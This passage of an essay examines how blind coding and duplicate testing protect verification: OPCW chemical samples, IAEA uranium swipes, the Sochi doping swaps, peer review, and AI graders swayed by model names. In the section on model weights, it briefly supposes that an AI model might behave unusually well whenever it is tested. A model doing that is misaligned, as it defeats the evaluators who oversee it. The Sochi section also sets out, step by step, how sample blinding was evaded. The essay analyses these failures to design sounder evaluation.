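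Lavrov made at least two factual errors, according to The Trench. BZ is a psychoactive compound, not a nerve agent, and the Soviet Union did have a variant of it, Substance 78. He also acknowledged that the laboratory had found A-234, a Novichok agent, so even a genuine trace of BZ would not have undermined the main British finding.

Lavrov's account and the OPCW's still conflict on two points. Lavrov spoke of BZ and its precursor, while the OPCW's explanation covers only the precursor. Üzümcü added that the laboratories had identified no other chemical, which rules out BZ itself. Outsiders can't compare these statements with the laboratory's report, because the OPCW withholds such reports even from its member states. Lavrov and Üzümcü also disagreed about whether the OPCW had omitted the finding from its own report. Üzümcü said that the report reflected the 3Q result. The OPCW had given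 the full version to all member states at Britain's request, so Russia, unlike the public, could check this.

The OPCW's explanation is much more plausible than Lavrov's. It had used such controls since at least 2003, and The Trench notes that Russia had approved the OPCW's investigative procedures. Lavrov offered no evidence that the precursor came from a Salisbury vial. Still, two laboratories reporting 3Q doesn't establish where it came from, since both would also have found it if it had been in the Salisbury material. Only a record of what each vial contained can establish that, and the OPCW kept that record.

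If Spiez was one of the two laboratories, the control showed that its chemists could detect a substance they had no reason to expect, and that they reported it even though it complicated the account of what had happened. The control was a weaker test of honesty, because Britain had publicly named a Novichok, and a chemist who found A-234 in one vial and 3Q in another could probably guess which was the real sample. The control also could not confirm the identification of A-234; the evidence for that was the second laboratory's agreement.

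The control had to be secret to work, but that secrecy also made the leak effective. A laboratory has to report on every vial without knowing which is the control, so anyone who reads its report without the key will see an alarming extra chemical. Spiez's spokesman, quoted by TASS, said that the laboratory's contract bound it to confidentiality and that it could not "confirm or deny anything". The OPCW's policy was to answer criticism only in meetings with its member states, and the next one was four days away. Russian media and officials used the BZ story to cast doubt on the whole analysis. TASS did carry the OPCW's denial on the day it was made, though it attributed Üzümcü's words to the head of the OPCW's laboratory.

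Russia had also asked the OPCW to name the laboratories, and the OPCW had refused. Anonymity protects laboratories from pressure, but it also prevents an accused state from finding out whether they all belong to its accuser's allies. The Swiss foreign ministry had weakened that anonymity on 27 March by saying that it was waiting for the results of investigations. One way to let states check the OPCW's account of the control would have been to give several governments, including Russia's, a sealed list of the control's contents before the samples went out. They could have opened it on the day Lavrov spoke.

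### Samples that may not leave the United States

The OPCW was free to send the Salisbury samples abroad, but it could not have done so with samples from an American town. When the U.S. Senate (1997) approved the Convention, it required the President to certify that no sample collected in the United States under the treaty would go to a laboratory outside the country. This rule, known as Condition 18, was meant to protect the trade secrets of American chemical manufacturers, because a sample from a factory can reveal a good deal about how the factory works.

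The OPCW wanted two laboratories to analyse every sample. The United States had one candidate, an army laboratory in Maryland, and in 2000 the State Department chose Livermore as the second. Livermore obtained its designation in February 2003. An American sample can now be analysed twice without leaving the country.

Two American laboratories can still catch each other's accidents and mistakes. They are much less likely to reveal a shared bias, which is a risk because both work for the same government. Condition 18 leaves some protection, since it does not stop the OPCW from sending its own controls and blanks into the United States, and an OPCW inspector can be present when the samples arrive, as happened at Livermore in 2003. But controls mainly test a laboratory's competence, and the main worry with these two is bias.

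The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) records objections by the treaty's supporters that the rule undermines confidence in verification and may give other countries an excuse for similar rules. Few countries could copy it and still have two laboratories at home. The March 2026 list has two laboratories each for China, India, Russia, South Korea and the United States, though one of India's is probably under suspension. The other 19 countries have one each. The rule is therefore practical mainly for a handful of powerful states, which are also the ones whose samples others would most want to check. It is also lopsided, because American laboratories may analyse everyone else's samples. The rule had little chance to cause a crisis in the treaty's first 17 years or so, because no state had demanded a challenge inspection, which follows an accusation by another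 member.

### Samples and model weights

AI developers have a stronger reason than chemical companies to keep their material on site. A model's weights are the product itself, and anyone who obtains them can copy them without limit, whereas a vial of waste water reveals only something about a factory, and the chemist uses it up. Governments may also forbid exporting weights for security reasons.

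If the weights of an American model are not allowed to leave the country, an international agency can get a second opinion in two ways. It can use two American evaluators, which has the problem of Condition 18. Or it can let foreign institutes test the model over the internet, on servers that the developer controls. The second option brings in other nationalities, but they all depend on the developer to supply the model they test. In chemistry, this would be like asking the inspected factory to fill a fresh vial for each laboratory.

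The analogy works best for models with published weights. Each institute can download the same file and compute a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. If the hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical. Chemists have no check this good. The OPCW Scientific Advisory Board's *Response to the Director-General's Request to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2016) shows that the portions of a split sample are only roughly identical and roughly stable. Soil is uneven, the original chemical may break down within weeks or months in bad cases, and a second analysis can miss traces that stick to the container walls. Breakdown products usually still reveal the original chemical, but two honest laboratories can get different results.

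A model that runs on the developer's servers is not comparable to a sealed vial. The developer can change the model between two institutes' tests, or serve one of them a compressed copy, and an ordinary internet connection has no equivalent of a fibre-optic seal. If the institutes' results differed, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was bias, chance or a different model.

A chemical's properties also stay the same when it is tested, whereas a model may behave differently in a test. If it behaves unusually well for every institute, their results will agree but all be wrong. Adding more institutes would not help unless at least one of them used a test that the model could not distinguish from ordinary use.

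The OPCW can make a control by adding a known chemical to a known liquid, but making a control model with equally certain abilities is much harder. The testers also want to know different things. Most OPCW analysis is done to find out whether a chemical is present, as Blum and Mamidanna point out, while AI testers usually want to know how much a model can do, and the answer depends on their effort. The closest parallel in chemistry is the laboratory that found an extra chemical in 2003 by concentrating its sample. For such cases, the OPCW had a minimum concentration of 1 to 10 parts per million for reportable findings. An AI agency could likewise set the number of attempts and the amount of computing for every institute. This would make the results comparable, but someone who wanted to misuse the model would not have to stay within those limits.

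## Coded samples in nuclear inspections and at the Sochi Olympics

A laboratory that received OPCW samples in the spring of 2018 could easily guess that they came from Salisbury. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use their nuclear material as declared, replaces the names of the country and the site with a code. It has a better chance of hiding a sample's origin because it analyses hundreds of samples a year from sites in many countries. The anti-doping laboratory at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi was also supposed to know its samples only by number, but according to the official investigation, Russian officials obtained the numbers.

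### What the IAEA hides, and from whom

The method dates from the 1990s, when IAEA inspectors could not carry out their usual checks at a nuclear facility in Iraq because bombing had destroyed it. They wiped the wreckage with cotton cloths and found traces of uranium that revealed what the facility had processed. *Swipe check* (Dixit, 2016) describes how such swipes became routine. An inspector opens a sealed kit on site, puts on fresh gloves and wipes surfaces with 6 to 10 cloths. The IAEA's instruments can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium, so inspectors may find evidence of work that the state has not declared even in a carefully cleaned plant.

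The cloths travel in two layers of bags to the IAEA's laboratories in Seibersdorf, Austria. There the agency's Department of Safeguards, which runs the inspections, gives each sample a new number. Technicians screen the cloth with gamma and X-ray instruments, which show roughly what is on it without damaging it. The IAEA then divides the samples between its own laboratory and a network of national ones. Dixit counted 19 of these in 2016, including laboratories in Russia, the United States, Brazil and Japan, while Wagman, in *Life cycle of a sample*, counts 16. The IAEA also mixes in quality-control samples, much like the OPCW's controls. Network laboratories take outside proficiency tests too. Jakopič, Buják and colleagues (2014), in *NUSIMEP-8*, report one in which 10 of them measured a uranium and plutonium solution.

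The code protects against unequal effort as well as lies. A swipe may hold a few revealing particles among many ordinary ones, and an analyst who stops looking early will probably miss them. A laboratory that knew a swipe came from an ally could search it carelessly without reporting anything false.

The Department of Safeguards controls the key that links the numbers to the sites, and the IAEA could not reach a conclusion without it. According to Wagman, analysts compare the laboratories' results with what the state has declared, and then a group of inspectors, analysts and other experts weighs them together with everything else the IAEA knows about that state. Uranium enriched to 4% is routine at a plant that has declared it but alarming at a site that has declared none. Blinding covers the measurement but not the interpretation, because the people who interpret the results have to know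 which country they are judging. Someone who wanted to bias the IAEA's conclusions would do better to influence those people than the laboratories.

### The uranium traces in Iran

Even with coded samples, the measurement itself can reveal where a sample came from. Uranium has several isotopes, which behave alike chemically but differ in weight. About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power stations and to around 90% for weapons, and specialists call anything at 20% or above highly enriched. The mixture of isotopes in a particle depends on the raw material and the process, so it can point to a particular plant or programme. Dixit calls the measurement of single particles "isotopic fingerprinting".

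In August 2003, PBS (2003) reported that samples from Natanz, an Iranian enrichment site, contained highly enriched uranium. Iran said the particles had arrived on contaminated equipment from abroad and that its own centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, had never gone beyond 1.2%. The United States alleged that Iran had produced the material itself. Nuclear Engineering International called the traces a keystone of the American claim that Iran was developing a nuclear weapon, so that claim depended heavily on where the particles came from.

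To check Iran's explanation, the IAEA needed samples to compare the particles with. In March 2004, Dawn relayed a *New York Times* report that the agency wanted Pakistan's permission to take samples from its enrichment plants. The Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had admitted secretly supplying enrichment equipment to Iran. That August, Radio Farda relayed a *Washington Post* report that inspectors had traced particles enriched to 54% to Pakistan's weapons programme, and particles enriched to 36% to Russian equipment, which Pakistan may have bought second-hand. The American researcher Michael Levi told the *Post* that the 36% uranium had to be Russian, because only Russia was producing that type.

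An analyst can reason as Levi did without seeing a label. A chemist in one of the network's laboratories who found 54% and 36% particles on the same cloth in late 2004 could have guessed from newspaper reports that it came from Iran. A Russian chemist would have been especially able to recognise the 36% material, and Russia had an obvious interest in how it got there. The analysts best able to identify the origin of a coded sample may therefore be the ones whose bias matters most.

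The agency's own reports were more cautious than the press. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004), the Director General wrote that most of the highly enriched uranium at Natanz and at a workshop in Tehran correlated reasonably well with the contamination on imported parts. The agency had also modelled the enrichment process in a possible country of origin. It found it plausible that Iran had not enriched this uranium at those two places, but Iran's explanation left several questions open:

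- why parts made in Iran carried mostly low-enriched uranium, when the imported parts that had supposedly contaminated them carried both kinds;
- why the contamination differed between sites if it all had the same source;
- why the 36% particles turned up mainly in three places.

Each of these questions compares one location with another, so a laboratory that saw only code numbers could not have asked them. The IAEA's own analysts need the key to make such comparisons.

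Better evidence arrived in May 2005, when another member state handed over centrifuge parts. The IAEA analysed swipes from the parts in its own laboratory instead of a national one. In the IAEA's September 2005 report, under the same title, the Director General wrote that the results "tend, on balance, to support" Iran's statement that most of the highly enriched uranium was foreign. The report did not name the state that had supplied the parts, but *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* identified it by crediting "the active cooperation of Pakistan".

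Journalists described the match as more certain than that. The Associated Press's *Tests Support Iran's Claims on Uranium* (2005) quoted a Western diplomat as saying that the tests had settled where the traces on the centrifuge parts came from. Nuclear Engineering International, drawing on the *Washington Post*, wrote that scientists had "definitively matched" them to the Pakistani equipment, but added that the results for low-enriched uranium were less clear. In its November 2005 report, the IAEA still said that it was difficult to reach a definitive conclusion about all of the contamination. Swipes from a site where Iran said the suppliers had stored the parts before shipping them showed no nuclear material.

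By August 2007 the IAEA and Iran had agreed that only one question about contamination remained. According to the agency's 2007 report, it concerned a small number of particles on equipment at a technical university in Tehran. The agency had also just accepted Iran's explanation that highly enriched particles at a waste store in Karaj came from leaking fuel from its research reactor. The fuel's recorded time in use was about the same as the time inferred from most of the particles.

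The analysis thus largely supported Iran against an American accusation, even though the United States is an influential member of the IAEA and has laboratories in its network. But the coding deserves only part of the credit, because the isotopic evidence countered the accusation, and that same evidence makes an anonymous sample recognisable.

### Bottles and numbers at Sochi

Urine samples in sport are easier to make anonymous, since a chemist looking for steroids doesn't need to know whose urine it is. Anti-doping officers divide each sample between two bottles, A and B, which carry a code number. The laboratory screens the A bottle and, if it finds something suspicious, runs a second analysis to confirm it. The athlete can then ask the laboratory to open and analyse the B bottle too.

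In May 2016, Grigory Rodchenkov, the former director of the Moscow and Sochi laboratories, publicly described how Russia had evaded this system. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) appointed Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor and sports arbitrator, to investigate. *The Independent Person Report* (McLaren, 2016) concluded that Russia had used one method in Moscow and another at Sochi.

From 2011, staff at the Moscow laboratory broke their own blinding by adding the athlete's name to every positive screening result and reporting it to the deputy sports minister, Yuri Nagornykh. He replied with "save" or "quarantine". If the order was "save", the staff entered a negative result in WADA's database and falsified their own records to match. McLaren recovered a spreadsheet from the 2013 World University Games in Kazan that listed 32 athletes with suspicious samples. The ministry told the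 laboratory to save the 17 Russians and quarantine the 15 foreigners. This was fraud as well as national bias, but it is a clear example of test results that depended on nationality.

International observers filled the Sochi laboratory, so its staff could not easily falsify results there. The alternative was to replace the urine before the laboratory analysed it, and for that they had to know which bottles belonged to which athletes. Rodchenkov gave McLaren this account of how they did it:

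1. The athlete sealed the bottles at the venue, photographed the code number and sent it to the sports ministry's centre for preparing national teams. An official there, Irina Rodionova, passed it on to Rodchenkov by phone or text.
2. Russia's anti-doping agency put the Russian samples into a late shipment and warned the laboratory's head of registration, Evgeny Kurdyatsev, that they were coming. He slipped the protected athletes' B bottles into the pocket of his lab coat.
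3. Around midnight, Kurdyatsev passed both bottles through a hole in the wall, from the secure area into an ordinary room next door.
4. Evgeny Blokhin, an officer of the FSB security service with a pass as a sewer engineer, took away the B bottles. He returned them up to two hours later with the caps off, and brought clean urine that the athlete had given months before.
5. Rodchenkov's team poured away the original urine and refilled the bottles. They added salt or water so that the density matched the figure on the athlete's form, and then sent the bottles back through the hole.

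A spreadsheet from February 2014 listed 37 protected athletes, and officials added others during the Games. No Russian athlete tested positive at Sochi. The second bottle gave no protection because it was in the same building as the first, where the same people could reach it.

### Evidence, verdicts and denials

Much of this account rests on Rodchenkov, who had run the scheme. McLaren, who had only 57 days to investigate, judged him truthful but did not try to interview anyone in Russia. He therefore looked for physical evidence. The Sochi bottles had been in storage in Lausanne since the Games, and an expert examined the caps of 11 B bottles chosen at random from those under suspicion. All 11 had scratches on the inside consistent with the use of a tool. McLaren's team also showed that someone could remove and reuse the caps, although it never discovered the FSB's method. Because all 11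 were already under suspicion, this result alone doesn't show how often bottles that nobody had tampered with have such marks.

The salt levels are stronger evidence of tampering. A London laboratory analysed 40 A samples and found that six contained far more salt than a human body produces without a life-threatening illness. Two of the six belonged to medal winners whose B bottles also had scratched caps. The DNA evidence was weaker. One athlete's three samples all contained the same person's DNA, as they would whether officials had swapped in the athlete's own clean urine or nobody had touched the bottles.

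This physical evidence includes no photograph of a code number. But nobody could swap in an athlete's own clean urine without knowing which bottle was whose, so if the swapping took place, the code numbers must have leaked somehow. In December 2016, McLaren reported further confirmation of the swapping in *WADA investigation of Sochi allegations* and found that swapping had become a monthly practice in Moscow after the Games. Wilson of the Associated Press reported that the wider conspiracy in this second report involved more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) then commissioned its own tests on the caps and the salt, described in its *Forensic analysis of Sochi samples* (2017).

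Individual guilt was harder to prove, partly because those running the scheme had poured away the original urine. In February 2018, the Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled on the appeals of 39 Russian athletes whom the IOC had punished over Sochi. It upheld 28 of the appeals because the evidence did not establish that those athletes had broken the rules. In the other 11 cases it confirmed a violation but replaced a lifetime Olympic ban with exclusion from the next Winter Games. The court said it was judging individual cases and not whether an organised scheme had existed, so the 28 successful appeals don't refute McLaren's finding that one had.

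President Putin's first response was fairly mild. He said that the officials named in McLaren's report would be temporarily suspended while Russia waited for more information, according to DW's *State-run Russian doping at Sochi identified, WADA wants ban*. Russia's Investigative Committee later denied the central allegation, saying that several laboratory staff, who could be prosecuted for false testimony, had testified that no swapping took place. Sports Integrity Initiative pointed out that McLaren had identified only a few people as taking part. Most of the staff could honestly have testified that they saw nothing, especially if the swaps happened around midnight in another room, and their testimony doesn't explain the salt.

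### What better procedures can repair

At Sochi, people who knew which number belonged to which athlete told others who were not supposed to know. In the uranium case, a chemist could guess a sample's origin from its content even if every official kept the secret. Better controls on duties, seals and custody can do much to prevent leaks like the one at Sochi, but very little to stop someone recognising a sample from its content.

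The athletes knew their numbers because they had sealed the bottles themselves. If someone from outside Russia had given every bottle a second number before it reached the laboratory, much as the IAEA does at Seibersdorf, the photographs would have been useless. It also matters who employs the people handling the samples. The officials who consolidated the Russian samples and received them at the laboratory were part of the scheme, whereas an inspected state has no role in the IAEA's coding. A rule against photographing the numbers would probably have achieved little, because the officials who should have enforced it had asked for the photographs.

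Seals are useful only if someone inspects them. The tampering at Sochi left scratches inside the caps, but McLaren's expert needed a microscope to assess them and did so more than two years after the Games. If outside experts had examined a few caps each night, they might have found the scratches in time.

Keeping the B bottles abroad is a stronger protection, though it would need a change in the rules. Even if an aeroplane had taken every B bottle to Switzerland on the day of the competition, Rodchenkov's team could still have tampered with the A sample, and the B bottle would have stayed shut because laboratories normally open it only after a positive A. The organisers would therefore also have to test some B bottles at random, which amounts to duplicate testing. Later retests can provide some of the same protection. In June 2016 the IOC ordered retests of samples from the 2012 London Games,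 and eight Russian samples tested positive for Oral Turinabol, one of the steroids in a mixture that Rodchenkov had devised. He had earlier warned the sports minister that reanalysing the London samples would get the Russian team into trouble.

That mixture shows that even urine samples can be recognised by their contents. Rodchenkov knew his own recipe, and could probably have picked out samples containing all three of its steroids without knowing their code numbers. But he would still not have known whose clean urine to put in the bottle, so a second number would have made the swap much harder.

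The IAEA cannot remove the isotopes that might identify a uranium sample, because they are what it wants to measure. It could send out imitations with the same isotopes. If a laboratory received one real swipe and three perfect imitations, a chemist who recognised the isotopic pattern would still have only a 25% chance of picking the real one. But the agency would have to know the pattern before it made the imitations, and at a new site the pattern is what it is trying to find out. It could also limit what each laboratory learns about a sample. The IAEA already sends samples out for two kinds of analysis, one of single particles and one of all the material on the cloth combined, and the combined result probably reveals less. If a laboratory recognises a sample anyway and distorts its report, the main remaining protection is a second laboratory without the same bias.

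An international agency that tested AI models under code names would need to guard against both failures. A developer that knew its model's code name could pass it to a friendly institute, as the athletes did with their bottle numbers. The agency could prevent this by assigning the code names itself after developers had delivered their models, and by keeping the list that links names to models away from every national institute. But testers have to read a model's answers to grade them, and if they can identify the model from those answers, which is called fingerprinting, keeping the list secret will not hide the developer.

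## Blind and duplicate review of papers and of AI answers

Fingerprinting matters little unless knowing a model's developer changes how graders mark its answers. Since at least the 1980s, scientists have run peer review experiments to measure how knowing who wrote a paper affects reviewers, who may be judging friends or competitors. More recently, researchers have begun to measure this kind of effect in AI graders.

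### Reviewers who can see the names

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment at a conference on web search and data mining. The researchers divided 242 reviewers at random into two equal groups and showed only one group the authors' names and affiliations. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, though 47 papers received three reviews instead of four.

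They then estimated how much a name changed the odds of a favourable review, using the blind reviewers' scores as a measure of the paper's quality. The odds are the chance of a favourable review divided by the chance of an unfavourable one. A famous author multiplied them by 1.63, a top university by 1.58, and a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook) by 2.10. A paper with a 25% chance of a favourable review would have a 35% chance with a famous author and a 41% chance with an author from a top company. Seeing the names also led reviewers to bid to review 22% fewer papers and to lean towards those from top universities and companies.

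*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) showed that, under some conditions, this statistical test can give a false positive for bias at least half the time. One cause is a poor measure of quality. Two blind reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, so if famous authors write better papers, some of the effect of quality could look like an effect of fame.

Experiments that send everyone the same paper avoid this problem. Tomkins and colleagues describe one in which Okike and colleagues invented a study, listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors, and had a journal send it to 256 reviewers. Among the 119 who replied, seeing the names roughly tripled the odds of a favourable verdict.

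A later experiment from the University of Innsbruck used a real economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, his former doctoral student, who had 42 citations. According to *Pandora's Box*, the experimenters invited 3,300 researchers to review it, and 821 agreed. Of those who saw only Smith's name, 38.5% agreed, compared with 30.7% of those who saw no name and 28.5% of those who saw only Inoua's. People who volunteer to review a Nobel laureate may already admire him, so the experimenters took the researchers who had agreed without seeing a name and randomly gave them a version with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. The version with Smith's name still got the highest marks.

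*Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) found similar evidence in 5,027 papers submitted to another conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, which began hiding authors' names in 2018. The most prestigious authors' scores fell significantly afterwards, although other things may also have changed from year to year.

The evidence on nationality is thinner and mixed. At the 2017 conference, seeing the names multiplied the odds for a paper from the reviewer's own country by 1.15. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.9, so this could easily be chance, but the experiment also could not rule out an effect as large as that of fame. In an experiment at the *American Economic Review* in the late 1980s, foreign authors did better when reviewers knew who they were. By contrast, a 1998 study in a medical field found American reviewers more likely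 to recommend papers from American institutions. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* found weak evidence that reviewers rate abstracts higher when they come from high-status countries and institutions.

Blinding therefore reduces prestige bias, but its effect on national bias is less certain. The peer-review experiments may understate national bias in AI evaluations, because a government institute testing a rival country's model has much more national interest in the result than a volunteer reviewing a paper on web search.

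### Reviewers who guess the author

Hiding authors' names is useful only if reviewers can't work them out. For *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017) asked reviewers at three computer science conferences to name any author they thought they could identify. Depending on the conference, 10% to 26% of reviews contained a correct guess. Most reviewers did not guess, but those who did were right 72% to 85% of the time.

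Anonymity looks weaker per paper than per review. Each paper had at least three reviewers, and for 25% to 50% of papers at least one of them identified an author. Similarly, an agency that adds graders to reduce random error would increase the chance that one of them recognises the model and tells the others.

One of the conferences asked reviewers how they had guessed who had written a paper. They most often cited its topic, followed by references to the authors' earlier work, data or code. Careful authors can disguise these references but can't change the topic. Reviewers who considered themselves experts guessed more often than others, but they weren't significantly more accurate at any of the conferences than reviewers who called themselves merely knowledgeable.

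Wrong guesses about authorship may matter too. At one of the conferences, the committee accepted 7% of the papers on which nobody guessed, 22% of those with a correct guess, and 25% of those with only wrong guesses. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers associate good work with well-known researchers. A grader who wrongly believes that an answer came from a rival's model could be as biased as one who is right, so an agency should record what its graders believe as well as how often they are correct. Le Goues and colleagues acknowledge that all six of them helped to run the review process at these conferences and favour blinding.

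AI has since made it easier to guess who wrote a paper. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave a language model only a paper's title and abstract and asked it to pick the author from five specialists in the same field. It was right 42% of the time, about twice the 20% expected from random guessing. Twenty researchers who judged five papers each were right 11% of the time. Because they did worse than chance, it is better to compare the model with chance than with them.

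A list of five candidates makes the task much easier than it would be for most scientific papers. Such a short list is realistic for frontier AI models, since only a few companies make them.

### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tried duplicate testing on its review process in 2014 and 2021. Each time, the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, analysed it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported on the larger 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

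| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35% |

If two committees each accept a share *p* of the papers at random, they will disagree on a share 2*p*(1 − *p*). In 2021 *p* was 0.227, which gives 35%. The real committees disagreed only somewhat less often than that. In both years, each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

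National bias can't explain these results. In 2021, the organisers hid authors' names, randomly split each paper's reviewers into two committees, and told neither committee that the other existed. Neither committee represented a country or a company.

Cortes and Lawrence traced the disagreement to the reviewers' opinions by breaking down each score from 2014:

score = quality that all reviewers recognise + the reviewer's strictness + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

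The formula resembles the one for an institute's test score but has no term for national bias. The variances of its three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After a correction for reviewers' strictness, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers about the split decisions. In 48% of the answers, the reviewers said the paper could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee had been right. In some cases one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed, so duplicate testing can help even where nobody is biased.

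Judgements about harm were even less consistent. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. AI institutes face a similar task when they decide whether an answer is dangerous. Opposite verdicts from two institutes on one borderline model are therefore weak evidence of national bias. The evidence would be much stronger if each institute consistently favoured its own country's models.

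Peer review is an unusually subjective form of testing, though. Two institutes should disagree far less when a program checks whether code works. But as Cortes and Lawrence point out, "Consistency does not imply correctness." If two committees both accepted the papers with the most references, they would agree perfectly and still choose badly.

### AI graders and the names of models

Pardasani and Singh (2026) tested identity blinding on AI graders in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*. They put 58 questions to three models: DeepSeek V4 Pro from China, OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B from the United States, and Sarvam M from India. Seven models then marked each stored answer twice, once with the name of the model that wrote it hidden and once with the name shown. No model marked its own answers. The names made little difference on factual questions. But on questions about the contest over computer chips,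 the Chinese model GLM 5.1 reportedly gave Sarvam M's answers 7 points more when the name was shown. On political questions, the American model Llama 3.3 gave GPT OSS's answers 1.56 points more.

There are several reasons to distrust these figures:

- The main results contain 36 comparisons between a grader and an author. Three have a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold, which means that chance alone would produce so large a gap less than one time in 20. With 36 comparisons, chance would produce about two such results anyway.
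- The strongest of the three has a p-value of 0.0042. A standard correction for 36 comparisons would require 0.0014.
- The comparisons rest on anything from 6 to 29 questions. The 1.56-point result comes from nine, and the 7-point result from a subset of the 17 political questions.
- The formula subtracts the score with the name from the score without it, so a positive gap should mean that naming the author lowered the score. The text treats positive gaps as increases.

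Pardasani and Singh call their work a pilot and say larger samples are needed to correct for multiple comparisons. The pilot is a good reason to run a bigger experiment, but it doesn't show that AI graders favour models from particular countries.

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral wrote 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten source conditions, such as no source, "a person from China" or the name of a model. This produced 192,000 ratings.

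When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of grader and author. Attributing the same statements to a person from China lowered the ratings all four models gave. DeepSeek's fell most, by 6% overall and 24% on international politics, which is the opposite of simply favouring its own country. DeepSeek rated one statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", and its stated reason was that a Chinese person should support Beijing's position. xAI's Grok 2 responded similarly when a statement supporting universal public healthcare was attributed to an American. The models seem to have judged whether a statement matched what they expected someone from that country to believe.

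The ratings measured agreement with opinions, not whether an answer was correct or dangerous. Attributing a statement to an unnamed AI model changed the ratings by less than 1%. The experiment therefore shows that a national label can distort an AI grader's judgement, but not how much a developer's nationality would affect marks in an ordinary model test.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of a label more precisely than earlier work. It tested whether AI graders favour their own work. To remove differences in writing style, the study had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then had the same models rate the choices from 1 to 7. Without labels, most graders gave their own choices higher marks, but this preference disappeared once the analysis corrected for the quality of the choices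 and the strictness of the graders, and excluded two graders that gave nearly everything the same marks.

Chae and colleagues then labelled selections either as the grader's own or as the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Selections labelled as the grader's own scored about 4.9 on average and the others about 4.5, regardless of which model had made them. All ten graders gave higher marks to selections labelled as their own. An institute that uses an AI grader from its own country could introduce a similar bias by leaving the models' names in.

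Reputation can have a similar effect. Chae and colleagues describe an experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) found that language models reviewing scientific papers favoured authors from highly ranked institutions, much as people do. The biases were clearer in the probabilities the models gave to each possible score than in the final scores, so an institute that looks only at final scores may miss some of the biases.

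Other evidence suggests that national cues sometimes matter little. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to look for national favouritism in models' answers about international conflicts, and found that hiding the countries' identities barely changed the scores. In a form of duplicate testing, GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, rescored all the answers and produced a consistent ranking.

Removing the names also doesn't stop a grader's own political views from affecting the grades. In Germani and Spitale's experiment, DeepSeek gave its own statements on Taiwan an average of 92% and Grok 2's 56%, though neither set was labelled with its source. If models from one country tend to take that country's side, a grader with the same views can favour their answers without recognising the models. A second grader with different views would reveal this bias.

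Unlike a person, an AI grader can start a new session with no memory of the last one, so an institute can have it mark the same answer without a name, with the right name and with a rival's name. The differences between the marks would show how much names affect that grader on that test, and the institute could publish them with its results.

### Committing to a score before the name appears

An institute may claim that it graded blind, but outsiders usually have to take its word. Pardasani and Singh propose a commit-then-reveal method, in which the grader fixes a score before learning the identity:

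1. The grader reads an answer without the author's name and chooses a score.
2. The grader adds a long random number, called a salt, and publishes a hash of the two together. Without the salt, anyone could compute the hash of every possible score and see which one matched.
3. The author's identity is revealed only after the hash is public.
4. The grader publishes the score and the salt. Anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

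Pardasani and Singh store the hashes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to rewrite. The ledger mainly gives each hash a reliable date, and an agency could get the same benefit by sending each hash to several governments before releasing the names.

A matching hash proves that the grader chose the score before the recorded time and did not change it afterwards. In the example, the Norland grader who gave Larch a 3 and Rowan a 5 for equivalent answers could no longer adjust either score after seeing the names.

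It does not prove that the grader didn't know the names. Someone might have leaked them, as Russian officials leaked the bottle numbers at Sochi, or the grader might have recognised the style, a weakness that Pardasani and Singh acknowledge. It also does not show that the scoring, the tasks or the elicitation were careful or fair. A dishonest grader could also commit to several scores and reveal only the most convenient one, so the rules would have to allow only one commitment per answer and treat a missing reveal as a failure.

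A biased organiser could wait for the scores and then swap the models' names, crediting the better answers to the home developer. To prevent this, the organiser also needs to commit to the list linking answers to models by publishing a salted hash of it before grading begins.

One of the conferences that Le Goues and colleagues studied used a simpler version with human reviewers, who saw the authors' names as soon as they submitted their first review. Its chairs reported that in a couple of cases the names helped reviewers understand a paper's contribution. Late disclosure also seems to do little harm. When Tomkins and colleagues revealed the names for the final discussion, reviewers who had been blind changed 41 scores and those who had seen the names from the start changed 32, and neither the number nor the size of the changes differed significantly. An agency could therefore let graders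 revise a score after the reveal, if it published both scores and the reason for the change.

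## Inspection teams and judging panels of mixed nationality

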